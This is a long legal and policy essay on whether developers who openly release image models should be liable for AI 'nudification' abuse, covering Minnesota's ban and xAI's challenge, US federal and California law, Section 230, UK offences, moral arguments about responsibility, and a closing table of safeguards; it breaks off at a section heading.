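In some ways the law is stricter than the European Union's ban. It has no exception for consent, so an AI service can break it even when an adult asks the service to undress her own photograph. It may also cover some pictures without nudity. The state's lawyers argue that it applies when software puts a fully clothed person in a Speedo, which the EU ban would not cover.

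The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. For 200 unlawful downloads, the maximum would be

200 × $500,000 = $100 million

The person in the picture can also sue for up to three times their actual losses, including mental suffering, and for punitive damages.

The text does not specify what the supplier must have known or intended. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that xAI reads it as making a company liable whenever a user makes a prohibited picture, even if the company tried to prevent it. Lawyers call this strict liability. A releaser could argue that "allow" implies some power to stop the user, which the releaser no longer has once somebody has downloaded the model. That is reasonable, but a court could answer that the releaser allowed the use when it published the file.

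### Applying it to weights

House File 1606 does not mention models or weights, but it covers software and downloads. A releaser therefore can't rely on the argument available in the EU that a model without an interface is not yet a "system". A releaser that publishes code for running the model along with the weights has published software. Weights published alone are harder to classify as software, because they do nothing until a program loads them.

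The releaser must also own or control the software. It doesn't control the copies on other people's computers, but it may still own the rights in them, and the law requires only one of the two. A model hub controls its website, so it is clearly exposed to liability when visitors can nudify a picture in a demonstration that runs there. The hub has a better defence if it only stores a file, because visitors then use the file rather than the website to nudify pictures.

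Most open-weight cases would probably depend on the law's exemption for tools that require "technical skill" from the user. The law defines this as the substantial use of individual technological or artistic skill and judgment in directing, shaping or controlling the output. The state gives Photoshop as an example of a permitted tool.

Installing an image model at home takes some skill, but that skill doesn't direct or shape a picture. If the user then types one sentence and gets a convincing nude, the exemption probably doesn't apply. The open-weight models most likely to break the law are therefore image-editing models that can already undress people when they are published.

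The releaser of a filtered base model is in a better position, because training a LoRA looks much more like skill in shaping the output. But someone who only downloads the finished LoRA needs hardly any skill, and it is unclear whether the law would then treat the base model's releaser, the modifier or both as having allowed the use.

The law is awkward to apply to likeness variants because it compares the finished picture with an original picture of the person. That works for an edited photograph, but a likeness variant is trained on several photographs, so there may be no single original to compare. The words "altered or generated" suggest that lawmakers wanted to include pictures made with these variants, but a defendant could dispute that.

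### xAI's free-speech challenge

xAI sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect. It argues that the law violates the First Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that protects free speech, because it restricts pictures according to their content and prohibits too many lawful ones. One of its examples is a satirical picture of a male politician as a shirtless strongman. The company also objects that strict liability would punish providers that prohibit nudification and enforce their rules.

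How far a law reaches the original releaser depends partly on how closely courts examine it. Courts apply strict scrutiny to a law that restricts speech because of its content, so the state must show that the law is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. For a content-neutral law, the state needs only a substantial interest, and the law must not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

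The Minnesota Attorney General's Office argues in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that the law regulates what a tool does, not what anyone says. It cites a 2026 appeals court ruling that computer code for making 3D-printed guns was not expressive, and an older ruling about software that breaks the copy protection on DVDs. It also argues that xAI has no speech at stake, because users decide what pictures to make.

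The gun-code ruling may matter even more for open weights than for Grok. A company that publishes weights, like a designer who publishes gun code, distributes a file that makes something when another person runs it. But unlike a gun file, an image model can make a practically unlimited range of pictures, most of them lawful. A court could accept that weights are functional and still worry that a penalty would discourage companies from publishing them at all.

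The state's answer about the shirtless politician is less convincing. It says the law fully exempts parody because it prohibits only pictures realistic enough to believe. But satire can be realistic and rely on its caption or context for the joke. For such pictures, the state argues instead that people can make them in Photoshop, but that is little help to people who can't use it.

On strict liability, the state points to how much xAI knows about its users and concludes that the company can find abuse and could have stopped more of it. The state quotes figures from xAI's complaint that the company had suspended 50,000 accounts in 2026 and sent more than 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. xAI had also said that it could switch the feature off selectively.

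None of this applies easily to the releaser of an open model, which has no accounts to suspend and cannot change the model for one state, as xAI apparently did with Grok. Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*, reports that Grok had changed in Minnesota before the judge ruled in September. The releaser could refuse downloads from Minnesota on its own page, but copies elsewhere would remain available. To hold the releaser strictly liable, the state would need to rely on choices made before release, such as what the releaser trained the model to do and whether it tested for nudification.

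The state's argument for regulating tools, and not just sharing, applies quite well to open models. It told the court that more than half of victims don't know who made the pictures, and that laws against sharing come too late because the harm begins when somebody creates the image. It compared those laws to putting buckets under a leak. One woman who testified for the bill learned that a friend of more than 20 years had used a family photograph from her private Facebook account to make such an image, and had done the same to over 80 other women.

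The state also draws on *Grokster*, a 2005 Supreme Court case about file-sharing software, for this argument. The court observed that when a product is very widely used to infringe copyright, suing every user may be impossible and suing the distributor may be the only practical option. But it held the distributors in that case liable because they had promoted their software for infringement. *Grokster* therefore helps the state against an app that advertises undressing, but much less against a company that publishes a general image model and forbids abuse in its licence.

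### Why the law is on hold

In an *Order* of 31 July 2026, Judge Donovan Frank refused to stop the law from taking effect the next day. xAI had asked for a temporary restraining order, a short emergency measure, almost three months after the governor signed the bill. Frank reasoned that a company facing immediate harm would have asked sooner. The order doesn't discuss free speech.

On 18 August the US Justice Department filed a statement in the case. According to Constantin's article, it took no side on whether to block Minnesota's law, although the headline says it backs xAI. The department argued that the law reaches further than federal law and warned that heavy state regulation could slow the AI industry.

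Frank then refused a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked the law during the lawsuit. *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026), a press release from the attorney general's office, quotes the 4 September ruling as finding that the balance of harms and the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State". Frank again relied on xAI's delay. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026) notes that the ruling left open whether the law is constitutional. Miller's *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal* (2026) reports that a few days later Frank also refused to suspend enforcement during the appeal.

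The Eighth Circuit appeals court disagreed on that last point and on 2 October granted xAI an injunction while the appeal continues, as MPR News reported in *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). September reports that described the law as in force were correct when published.

The order is one sentence long and gives no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), which relays a report by CBS Minnesota. The judges may doubt that the law is constitutional, or they may only have wanted to keep things as they were before August. In February, the same court refused to block Minnesota's law on election deepfakes. The state legislator who challenged that law had waited 16 months, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026),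 whereas xAI waited less than three, so the two decisions are compatible.

It is also unclear whom the injunction protects. News reports say the whole law is on hold, but according to Frank's July order, xAI asked the court to bar enforcement against xAI. If the appeals court granted only that, the attorney general could still enforce the law against other companies, including those that publish weights. The attorney general is the only defendant, so the injunction probably doesn't stop victims from bringing their own claims.

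Kosseff (2026), in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, thinks the appeal may settle what state of mind an AI company needs before a state can hold it liable. That would affect open releasers more than whether this law survives. If the Constitution requires that a company knew of a particular abusive use, one that can't see what users do would rarely be liable. If it requires only recklessness about a known risk, the history of Stable Diffusion would be strong evidence against anyone who published a similar model without safeguards.

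### Federal law and California

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish NCII online, including realistic AI-generated pictures of identifiable people. For pictures of adults, the publication must also cause harm or be intended to. Because the offence is publishing a picture, it doesn't cover someone who makes a fake nude and keeps it, or a company that releases a model.

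The Act's other main part requires certain sites to remove such a picture within 48 hours of a valid request from the person in it, and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies they know of. Sites had until 19 May 2026 to set up a removal process, and the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, enforces the requirement. It applies mainly to sites whose purpose is to host material from their users. That description could fit a model hub, which would then have to take down a sample picture on a model's page but not the model itself, because a file of weights is not a picture of anyone.

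California has tried to cut nudification sites off from the businesses they depend on. MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* lists California and Texas among the states that have passed laws aimed at operators. Under California's Assembly Bill 621, which took effect in January 2026, people depicted in sexual deepfakes can also sue anyone who knowingly facilitates or recklessly assists the abuse. The law presumes that a company is doing this if it supplies a service that keeps a deepfake pornography site running and continues for more than 30 days after receiving notice and evidence.

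This works well against a web host or a payment company, which can close an account. It could also reach a developer that sells a nudification site access to an image model through its own servers. But a company that published its weights two years ago provides no ongoing service, so it has nothing to switch off when the notice arrives. A hub can cut the site off only if the site still sends its customers' photographs to a demo running on the hub's computers.

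Public authorities have also taken legal action against operators directly. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the people behind 16 of the most visited nudification websites, relying mainly on California's law against unfair business practices. A court can decide such a case without ruling on base models, because the sites advertise undressing as their product. The usual difficulty is finding the operators, who may be anonymous or abroad. An original releaser is often a well-known company that is easy to find and has money, which makes it a tempting defendant even where the case against it is weaker.

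### Section 230

Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law from 1996, the provider of an online service does not count as the publisher of information somebody else provided. This is the main reason American courts rarely hold social networks liable for what their users post. Section 230 doesn't protect anyone from federal criminal law. House File 1606 leaves Section 230's protection in place, as Davis and Pampuch (2026) note in *Nudification technology*, a summary by the Minnesota House's nonpartisan research staff.

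A hub that stores a modifier's LoRA file has a fairly conventional claim to this protection, because someone else made the file. The claim is weaker when the hub runs a demonstration on its own computers, because those computers generate a new picture from the photograph and sentence the user supplies.

An original releaser can't claim that somebody else provided its weights. It could argue that the harmful information is the abusive picture, which the user provided. But Section 230 treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as a provider of it, and a releaser that trained the model on nudity arguably helped to create every nude the model generates. On the other hand, the user chose the victim, and a modifier may have supplied most of what makes the picture abusive. It is also uncertain whether a company that only publishes a file runs an online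 service as the law defines it.

Minnesota's courts haven't had to decide any of this for image models. The social network X tried to use Section 230 against the state's election-deepfake law, but a federal judge ruled in December 2025 that X lacked standing, meaning it was not entitled to bring that claim, according to FindLaw.

### What a victim would have to prove against a releaser

Victims have begun to sue xAI. Minnesota's brief lists a class action by five children, lawsuits by two Arkansas families, and a claim by a British member of Parliament. According to the brief, xAI's parent company, SpaceX, has set aside over half a billion dollars for these and other possible losses. These plaintiffs are all suing a company that ran the model and produced the pictures on its own computers. A victim who sued the developer of an open base model would face several more problems.

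A victim would need to show which model made the picture, which is hard if the abuser made it at home. Her chances are probably best if the picture came from a nudification site, because a court can order the site's operator to hand over documents.

Then she would have to prove that publishing the model caused her harm. The company would say that the abuser could have used a different model. That argument gets stronger as more models become available, so it favours companies that release later. Even if there were substitutes, a court might still find that the model was a substantial cause because it was the one the abuser used.

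The abuser's crime also comes between the release and the harm. American courts often treat a deliberate crime by someone else as breaking the chain of responsibility, but the crime doesn't excuse a defendant whose conduct was careless because of the risk of that very crime. A hotel that leaves its guests' doors without working locks, for example, may still be liable for a burglary. The evidence of foreseeable misuse that Kamachee and colleagues collected would help show that the exception applies, especially against a company that released a video model after 2023 with no safeguards. The claim is harder if a modifier had to retrain the model first, because two people's deliberate acts then come between the release and the harm.

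A negligence claim first requires a duty of care, and courts are reluctant to make people responsible for controlling strangers. The victim would therefore have to base her claim on the company's own decision to publish a dangerous product without reasonable precautions. The company would respond that such a duty would be owed to everyone who has ever been photographed.

Product liability may avoid some of these problems, because a maker can be liable for a defective product without being careless. In 2025 a federal court in Florida allowed a product claim over a chatbot made by Character Technologies, and Minnesota cites the ruling as support, but that company supplied and operated a finished app. The traditional American rule covers products that someone sells, that reach the user without substantial change, and that cause physical harm to people or property. Companies give open weights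 away, modifiers often change them, and a fake nude mostly harms a person's dignity, mental health and relationships. States differ on all three points, so none of these obstacles rules out a claim everywhere.

These problems would be smaller if a nudification site's records showed that it ran an image-editing model exactly as published, and the developer had never tested whether the model would undress people. The victim could then prove which model made the picture, nobody else would have modified it, and the missing test would be evidence of the developer's carelessness. She would still have to persuade a court that the developer owed her a duty of care. A claim over a likeness variant that a stranger trained at home would face nearly all of these problems.

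### The United Kingdom

British criminal law applies first to the person who makes the picture. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has made it an offence in England and Wales to intentionally create a fake intimate image of an adult without their consent, or to ask someone else to create one. Reasonable belief in consent is a defence. Unlike the American TAKE IT DOWN Act, the offence applies even if nobody else sees the picture, and it covers both the person who requests an image on the 4chan board and the person who makes it.

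The Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025, proposed up to five years in prison for making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply a "CSA image-generator". The definition covers programs and any information in electronic form, which is broad enough to cover a LoRA file or a full set of weights. This wording avoids the EU's difficulty over whether a model is a system.

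The bill covers only tools "made or adapted" for creating child sexual abuse images or helping to create them. That describes the models that IWF analysts found on a dark-web forum, and it would let police charge someone who has such a model but no images. Publishing a general-purpose base model would not be an offence under this wording, because the model isn't made for that purpose, even if it can produce such images. A releaser whose model was accidentally trained partly on CSAM would also fall outside it. Parliament can still change the wording before passing the bill.

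In December 2025 the government announced that it would also ban the creation and supply of nudification tools. The effect on open models depends largely on whether the offence covers only tools designed to undress people in images or any tool that can do so. A design test would cover apps that advertise undressing and modifiers who train a LoRA for it, but not general image editors. A capability test could cover an editing model that undresses people on request, along with a good deal of ordinary photo software.

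The UK's Serious Crime Act 2007, a general law on helping criminals, might reach further. A person can commit an offence under it by doing something capable of assisting a crime, if they believe that the crime will happen and that their act will assist it. A company that publishes a realistic image model surely knows that somebody will misuse it. But the Act protects people who acted reasonably in the circumstances. A company with a lawful product, millions of ordinary users and some safeguards could probably rely on that defence. The defence would be harder to use for a company that kept promoting a model after learning that people mainly used it for abuse.

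## What are the arguments for and against holding the original releaser responsible?

American and British law mostly leaves alone a company that publishes a general-purpose image model with some safeguards. People who argue about whether the company ought to be responsible anyway often mean different things by "responsible". They may mean that the company helped cause the harm, deserves blame for it, had a duty to prevent it, or owes money to the person harmed, and any one of these can be true without the others.

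A company helps cause a fake nude if the picture would not have existed without its model. But whether the company is to blame depends on what it knew and what it could reasonably have done. If it filtered its training data and tested the model before publishing it, and a modifier then spent weeks teaching the model to produce nudity, it is hard to say what the company did wrong. A company that publishes an editing model without testing it is careless even if, by luck, nobody misuses the model.

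A duty to prevent harm can arise after a blameless release. If a company learns that a popular app uses its model to undress people in photos, it may have a duty to warn others or publish a safer version. Who should bear the loss is a separate question. Employers often have to pay for harm their employees do at work, even when the employers did nothing wrong. A government could make model developers pay into a fund for victims on a similar basis.

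People often use an argument about one kind of responsibility to dispute another. "We can't control our users" is a good reply to the claim that the company should have prevented a particular picture, but not to the claim that it should have tested the model before publishing it.

### What the releaser could foresee and prevent

Those who would hold the original releaser responsible start with what the company knew. Kamachee and colleagues conclude that developers who publish capable video models without adequate safeguards "foreseeably contribute to mitigatable downstream harm". That conclusion covers both causing harm and failing to prevent it, but it doesn't mean the developer shares the abuser's guilt or owes the victim money.

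An opponent can reply that carmakers and knife makers also foresee deaths. That is true, and foreseeing harm is not enough to make anyone responsible for it. It matters when the company could have taken a reasonable precaution. American judges sometimes decide whether someone was careless by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would have prevented. For an image model, a precaution is worth taking if

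C < n × s × h

where C is its full cost, including the cost to lawful users, n the number of abusive pictures people would otherwise make, s the share it prevents, and h the harm from an average picture. Suppose, with invented figures, that a safeguard costs $100,000 and prevents 2% of 50,000 pictures. That is 1,000 pictures, at $100 each. Many of them may show the same person, but few people would value the harm of a fake nude at less than $100. A safeguard that fails 98% of the time can therefore still be worth its cost.

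Supporters add that the releaser can often prevent harm with the least effort. A few companies train the base models, while thousands of people modify them and an unknown number use them. One experimental safeguard against fine-tuning took about an hour to apply on a single graphics processor. But this argument doesn't apply when someone trains a variant to depict a particular actress, because the easiest precaution then is for the modifier not to publish it or for the hub to delete it. The releaser is in the best position to act when its unmodified model undresses people.

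Nobody can undo an open release. Supporters of holding the releaser responsible conclude that it should take more care beforehand, just as engineers test satellites more thoroughly than cars because they can't repair a satellite after launch. Opponents conclude that a company can't be responsible for something it no longer controls. That is a fair defence against a duty to police users after release, but the company had full control of the model until it chose to publish the weights.

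The last argument for responsibility is that the releaser benefits when people adopt its model. It may gain customers for its paid services, attention from investors and free improvements from volunteers. Many users rejected Stability AI's filtered version 2.0, so some of version 1's popularity probably came from people who wanted nudity. Most of that use may have been lawful, and making money from a popular product doesn't make a company blameworthy. The argument supports compensation better than blame, since it seems fair that those who profit from an activity should help pay for its damage. It hardly applies to a university laboratory that earns nothing from its model.

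### How open-source developers see it

*Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (Widder, Nafus and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with eleven members of a project that makes free face-swapping software. The project publicly opposes non-consensual pornography and bans people who ask for help making it. Its members still mostly believed they could do little about misuse.

One project leader said of the software, "There are no restrictions on it. And we can't do anything about that." One reason was "Freedom 0", the free-software principle that anyone may use a program for any purpose. But Widder and colleagues note that a leader who complained about this lack of control had helped to choose the licence. By the time of the interviews, changing it would have required the consent of many anonymous contributors. The leader had little control by then but had been able to choose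 earlier, much as a company can before it publishes weights.

In Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open source project from being used for evil* (2022), Widder explains that the Free Software Foundation opposes licence terms that forbid even torture, because nobody could enforce them. If one developer banned use in war and another banned use in meat production, users would struggle to obey all the licences and might turn to proprietary software. This is a good argument against relying on licences to prevent NCII, but a much weaker one against filtering training data, which doesn't require users to obey anything.

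The project's leaders had also discussed a filter that would stop the software from making pornography. They decided against it because anyone could remove the filter and because they feared users would move to a copy of the project run by people with no ethical rules. One participant disagreed, saying that most people who want such pornography care only about the result and would not know how to remove a filter. Both views are partly right, since a filter stops beginners only until they find a version without it.

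Others compared the software to paint, since nobody blames a paint manufacturer for an offensive picture. The comparison is weak for modern image models because a painter supplies nearly all the skill, while an image model produces the anatomy, the lighting and the match between face and body. Widder and colleagues argue more generally that a tool's design makes some uses easier than others, even if the user still chooses among them.

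Some participants thought that spreading deepfakes would protect people by teaching them to distrust videos. This might help against political fakes, but non-consensual intimate imagery can hurt someone even when every viewer knows it is fake. Ding and Suresh cite a study in which labelling pornographic deepfakes as fictional didn't make people consider them less wrong.

The developers sometimes knew more and had more influence than they suggested. One leader learned of pornographic uses from crash reports but ignored that information because the reports helped to improve the software. Outside pressure also changed the project's conduct. After Google removed the project from search results and GitHub put it behind a login page, its leaders responded by making public statements on ethics, adopting a code of conduct and cleaning up pornographic images on the project's GitHub pages.

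Widder and colleagues studied eleven men from one hobby project, who can't represent the companies that train image models. They chose the project because its members were unusually willing to discuss ethics, so other developers may take misuse less seriously.

The study makes a useful distinction between harm from a flaw in the software and harm from using software that works as intended. If a model draws a nude woman when someone asks for an ordinary portrait, it has a flaw that open publication helps outsiders find and fix. But when someone asks a model to make a nude image of a classmate and it does, the model is working as intended, and publication lets more people use it that way. Openness therefore helps hold developers accountable for flaws but does much less to expose misuse.

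### Later choices and lawful uses

Opponents of holding the original releaser responsible emphasise that the abuser freely chooses to do wrong. The abuser picks the victim and asks for the picture, often using a variant of the model that someone else deliberately made. On this view, blaming the releaser takes attention away from the people who intended the harm.

But blaming one person for a harm doesn't require blaming another less. If a gun owner leaves a loaded gun where teenagers can reach it and one of them fires it, both the owner and the teenager are to blame. The abuser's choice is a strong reason not to punish the company that released the model as if it had made the picture, but only a weak reason to excuse it from taking precautions, since those precautions are meant to make such choices harder to carry out.

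The defence also depends on what the developer made. Ding and Suresh criticise safety policies that assume a trustworthy technology and a malicious user. Some programs exist only to undress people, so their developers intended the abuse too. Hosts can sometimes tell such tools from general ones. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) describes how GitHub quickly removed one set of deepfake models but kept a more general face-swapping project. But a general purpose isn't always proof of good intentions. According to Ding and Suresh, the creators of the most popular face-swapping program also built the largest website for sexual deepfakes, to encourage people to use their code.

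General image models have many lawful uses, and precautions can damage some of them. Kamachee and colleagues accept that a model needs nearly the same abilities to make consensual sexual images as to make nonconsensual ones. Open publication also has benefits that a closed service can't fully provide. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) mentions independent inspection, easier adaptation to local needs and more competition among companies that build on the models.

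Opponents of releaser liability warn that open releasers may be unable to follow rules that make developers responsible for later use, because they can't monitor or moderate what people do with their models. Companies that keep their models closed can do both, and large ones can afford lawyers. Heavy liability could therefore leave image generation to a few big firms.

The severity of this problem depends on the rule. Making developers pay for every abusive picture would probably drive many small ones away from open release. A duty to take reasonable precautions would burden them less. Kamachee and colleagues describe an Arkansas law from April 2025, Act 827, that lets the state's attorney general sue the developer of an image generator that someone used to make a deepfake. The developer is liable only if it lacked "reasonable safeguards". The law covers both open and closed models, but the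 quoted wording leaves unclear whether a safeguard that users can easily remove is reasonable.

Even a duty of this kind could burden small developers, such as university laboratories, more than large ones. Kamachee and colleagues make this point about staged release, in which a developer tests a model with a limited group before publishing the weights. But several of the models discussed most in research on non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) come from large companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, which can afford staged release. Concern for small developers is a reason to adjust the duty to a developer's resources, but it doesn't justify exempting everyone.

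### What a new release adds

Kapoor and colleagues argue that both sides need to measure marginal risk, the harm that an open model adds beyond what other tools already allow. They propose six steps for measuring it and apply them to non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII).

| Step | What the analyst has to establish | Their answer for NCII in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would misuse the model, and how | Individuals and online groups who sexualise pictures of acquaintances or public figures |
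| Existing risk | How much harm happens without open models | Photoshop and face-swapping were already in use, and people had made over 100,000 sexualised images with one Telegram bot |
| Existing defences | What already limits the harm | Little prevents people from making images, but websites can remove known ones |
| Marginal risk | What open models add | Fine-tuning for particular people, easy use by non-experts, and removable safeguards |
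| New defences | How easily society can adapt | Stopping the spread of base models is generally not feasible, but acting against models made for NCII is |
| Uncertainty | Which assumptions could be wrong | Better safeguards won't fix models already released, and abuse may move to smaller or encrypted platforms |

They conclude that open models pose considerable marginal risk for NCII, even though they are otherwise sceptical of claims about the dangers of open models. They checked seven earlier studies of various kinds of misuse and found that six had not completed all the steps, but they stress that this doesn't make those studies wrong.

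The answer at the fourth step depends heavily on what Stable Diffusion is compared with. It made abuse much easier for beginners than Photoshop did, but since the Grok episode its difference from closed services is less clear. A fair comparison also has to consider how long abuse can continue, as well as how much occurs. xAI could change Grok for everyone afterwards, which isn't possible with downloaded copies of Stable Diffusion.

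The most difficult comparison for a new releaser is with older open models. Uploads to Civitai of model variants made to depict celebrities jumped when Flux came out, and the IWF found far more AI videos of child abuse in a year when new open video models were released. We would expect both increases if a clearly better model adds to the harm, though neither increase proves that the new models caused it. A model no better than SDXL would probably add much less.

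Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method isn't enough to decide whether a company should publish, because it doesn't weigh the benefits of openness against the risks. It also doesn't establish blame, because the amount of harm a release adds doesn't show how careful the company was. A release can add a lot of harm even if the company took every reasonable precaution.

### When every releaser points to another model

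One developer interviewed by Widder and colleagues said that people would have used another app if their project hadn't existed. Any later releaser can say something similar. The claim may be true of any one releaser, but if all of them rely on it, it leads to the strange result that no one is responsible.

Suppose ten companies publish equally good models, and people use them to make 1,000 abusive pictures a month. If any one company had held back, abusers would have used the other nine models and made just as many. Each company's marginal contribution is therefore

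1,000 − 1,000 = 0

and the ten contributions add up to zero, even though there would have been no pictures without the models. Counting by date of release gives a different answer, with the first company adding all 1,000 pictures and the others none. Economists sometimes average over every possible order of release, a method called the Shapley value. Each company then has a one-in-ten chance of coming first, so its share is 100 pictures.

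The zero is the right number for a company deciding whether holding back alone would protect anyone. But a lawmaker considering a rule for all ten companies has to count all 1,000 pictures, since the rule could affect every one of them. The existence of other models may therefore weaken a victim's claim that one company caused her harm, but it can't justify exempting every company from a duty.

A real rule would achieve less than the example suggests, because old models remain in circulation and foreign developers may ignore it. Kamachee and colleagues call the point about existing models the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument and respond that early releases also shape later ones. Users build tools and communities around the first popular models, and other developers copy what seems normal. This is plausible, but the reception of Stable Diffusion 2.0 shows that one company's example can have little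 influence.

Delaying a technology has value, although several of the interviewed developers argued against stopping work because it would only cause a delay. If a company publishes a much better video model six months later and nobody else fills the gap, people can't use it for abuse during those months. Lawful users also have to wait, so the delay is worthwhile only if the company uses the time to reduce the risk.

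### Video recorders and file sharing

American courts have faced a similar problem in copyright law, when people misuse a copying tool that a company supplies. In 1984 the Supreme Court decided that Sony was not liable for selling video recorders, even though it knew some buyers would copy television programmes illegally, because the recorder was capable of substantial lawful uses. People mainly used it to record programmes and watch them later.

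In *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd.* (2005), which Minnesota cites against xAI, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against two companies that gave away file-sharing software. Their systems had no central server, so the companies didn't know when someone copied a particular file. A lower court had treated this as a defence, but the Supreme Court looked at evidence of what the companies intended. They had courted former users of Napster, an earlier service notorious for illegal copying. They had not tried to develop filters, and their advertising income grew as people used the software more. The court added that the advertising income alone would not have proved bad intent.

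The U.S. Supreme Court narrowed the rule in March 2026 in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Music companies had sent Cox, an internet provider, 163,148 notices about illegal copying by its subscribers. According to the companies, Cox disconnected only 32 subscribers for illegal copying. A jury awarded the companies $1 billion, but the Supreme Court reversed the decision. It held that a supplier contributes to someone else's infringement only if it intended the infringement, either because it encouraged it or because it offered a service tailored to it. Knowing about the infringement and doing too little to stop it is not enough.

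All nine justices agreed on the outcome but not on the reasoning. AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026) reports that Justice Sotomayor would have kept wider grounds for liability. AIPLA, the association of intellectual property lawyers that published this notice, had filed a brief in the case.

By these standards, a company that publishes a general image model would almost certainly escape liability, because the model has many lawful uses and there is no sign that Stability AI or Alibaba advertised theirs for NCII. Someone who trains a LoRA file for undressing people would have difficulty escaping liability, because the file is tailored to abuse. So would the developers who built a deepfake pornography site to promote their face-swapping program, however many lawful uses the program has.

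An image model, however, supplies much of the abusive picture itself, including a convincing body that it learned to draw from training data the releaser chose. Sony's recorder contained no television programmes, and Cox only carried other people's data. The releaser's contribution is therefore larger than Sony's, especially if the model could already undress people when it was released.

The harm in these copyright cases also differs from the harm of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). In *Grokster*, the court wanted to protect artists without discouraging new technology. A payment can largely make up for lost music sales, but it does much less for a girl whose classmates have seen a fake nude of her. In *Cox*, the court also relied on the fact that the Copyright Act doesn't expressly make anyone liable for another person's infringement. A legislature can write a different rule for NCII,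 so these cases are better evidence of how American judges treat general tools than of what a fair rule for image models would be.

Copyright law also has a second kind of liability, for a company that profits from infringement and has the right and ability to stop it but doesn't. A similar rule for NCII would cover a hub that earns money from demonstrations on its own computers. It would rarely cover an open releaser, who can't stop users after publication. A rule based only on continuing control would therefore reward companies for giving up control.

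### Dual-use goods

Some chemicals and machine tools have ordinary civilian uses but can also help someone make weapons. Governments often require exporters of such dual-use goods to get a licence, find out who the buyer is and refuse suspicious orders. An exporter who makes these checks is not normally to blame if a buyer deceives them and later misuses the goods. The comparison supports holding the original releaser of an image model to a duty of care, but not blaming them automatically for every misuse.

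The most obvious difference between an open releaser and a commercial vendor is that the releaser has no particular buyer to check. Widder and colleagues contrast open-source projects with Google's decision not to renew a contract with the US military after employees objected that its software could improve drone strikes. Google knew the customer and the intended use, and could end the relationship. A project that publishes code for everyone can at most refuse to help people who admit to misusing it, as the face-swapping project did.

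The comparison with chemical sales is even weaker because models can be copied. A customer can use a tonne of a chemical only once, but someone who downloads a model can share any number of copies and still have the original. Checking the first thousand people who download a model would achieve little if one of them then shared it publicly.

Opponents of holding the releaser responsible can conclude that export rules don't suit open models. Supporters can answer that a supplier who can't check its customers should be more careful about what it supplies. Know-your-customer rules would effectively ban the open release of most image models, which would be hard to justify when so many people use them lawfully. The supporters' answer is more persuasive for an editing model that undresses people on request, because its developer can discover the problem by testing the model, without knowing who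 will download it.

### The facts in dispute

The two sides disagree less than it often seems. Kapoor and colleagues accept that open models have made the problem of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) considerably worse. Kamachee and colleagues think that powerful open models are probably inevitable and don't propose banning them. Much of the remaining disagreement is about facts that researchers could investigate.

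The most important unknown is how much abuse a safeguard prevents once people can share modified versions of the model without it. Laboratory tests measure how quickly fine-tuning removes a safeguard, but not how many teenagers give up before they find a modified copy. If most give up, the case for requiring the original releaser to add safeguards is strong, even though experts can defeat them. If nearly all find a copy within a day, the requirement would achieve little.

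The case for holding the original releaser responsible also depends on how often abusers use a model without modifying it. Two nudification sites labelled their model as Qwen, but outsiders don't know whether the operators had modified it. If unmodified models are common on such sites, developers can't blame modifiers for most of the harm, but that defence is much stronger if nearly all the sites use heavily retrained models.

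The sides also disagree about how much safeguards burden developers and reduce image quality. Experiments on filtering training data have found effects ranging from no measurable loss of quality to worse images of a few ordinary subjects. There is little evidence about the burden on small developers. It is easier to justify requiring a precaution that takes an hour and spoils a few swimwear pictures than one that makes a model bad at drawing people.

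When a careful company publishes a model and an anonymous abuser misuses it, better evidence would not settle who should pay. If compensation requires fault, the victim bears the loss unless someone finds the abuser. If it doesn't, companies that did nothing wrong must pay for other people's crimes, and they will probably pass some of the cost on to lawful users.

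## What should a developer do before and after releasing an image model?

A developer can do most to prevent abuse before it publishes an image model's weights, because it can still change the model, delay the release or cancel it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists 16 unsolved technical problems with making openly released models safer. Many of the measures it discusses also appear in Safety by Design, a set of child-safety commitments that Thorn and All Tech Is Human persuaded large AI companies to sign. The measures differ in when they work and who bears the burden.

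| Measure | When it works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the model and altered copies of it | Before the weights are public | Computing and specialist staff |
| Trial period on a hosted service | Before the weights are public | Delay, and the expense of running a service |
| Gated download | Until one recipient shares the file | Waiting and loss of privacy for honest users |
| Hosted access only | As long as the company runs the service | Outsiders can't study the model or run it privately |
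| Licence that forbids some uses | After release, against people the developer can identify | Legal fees and lost lawful uses |
| Published safety report | Before and after release | Criticism, and possibly a guide to the weakest models |
| Watching for abusive variants | After release, on public sites | Continuing staff time |
| Withdrawal or replacement | After release, for new downloads | Disruption for people who built on the model |

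### Hosted access and trial periods

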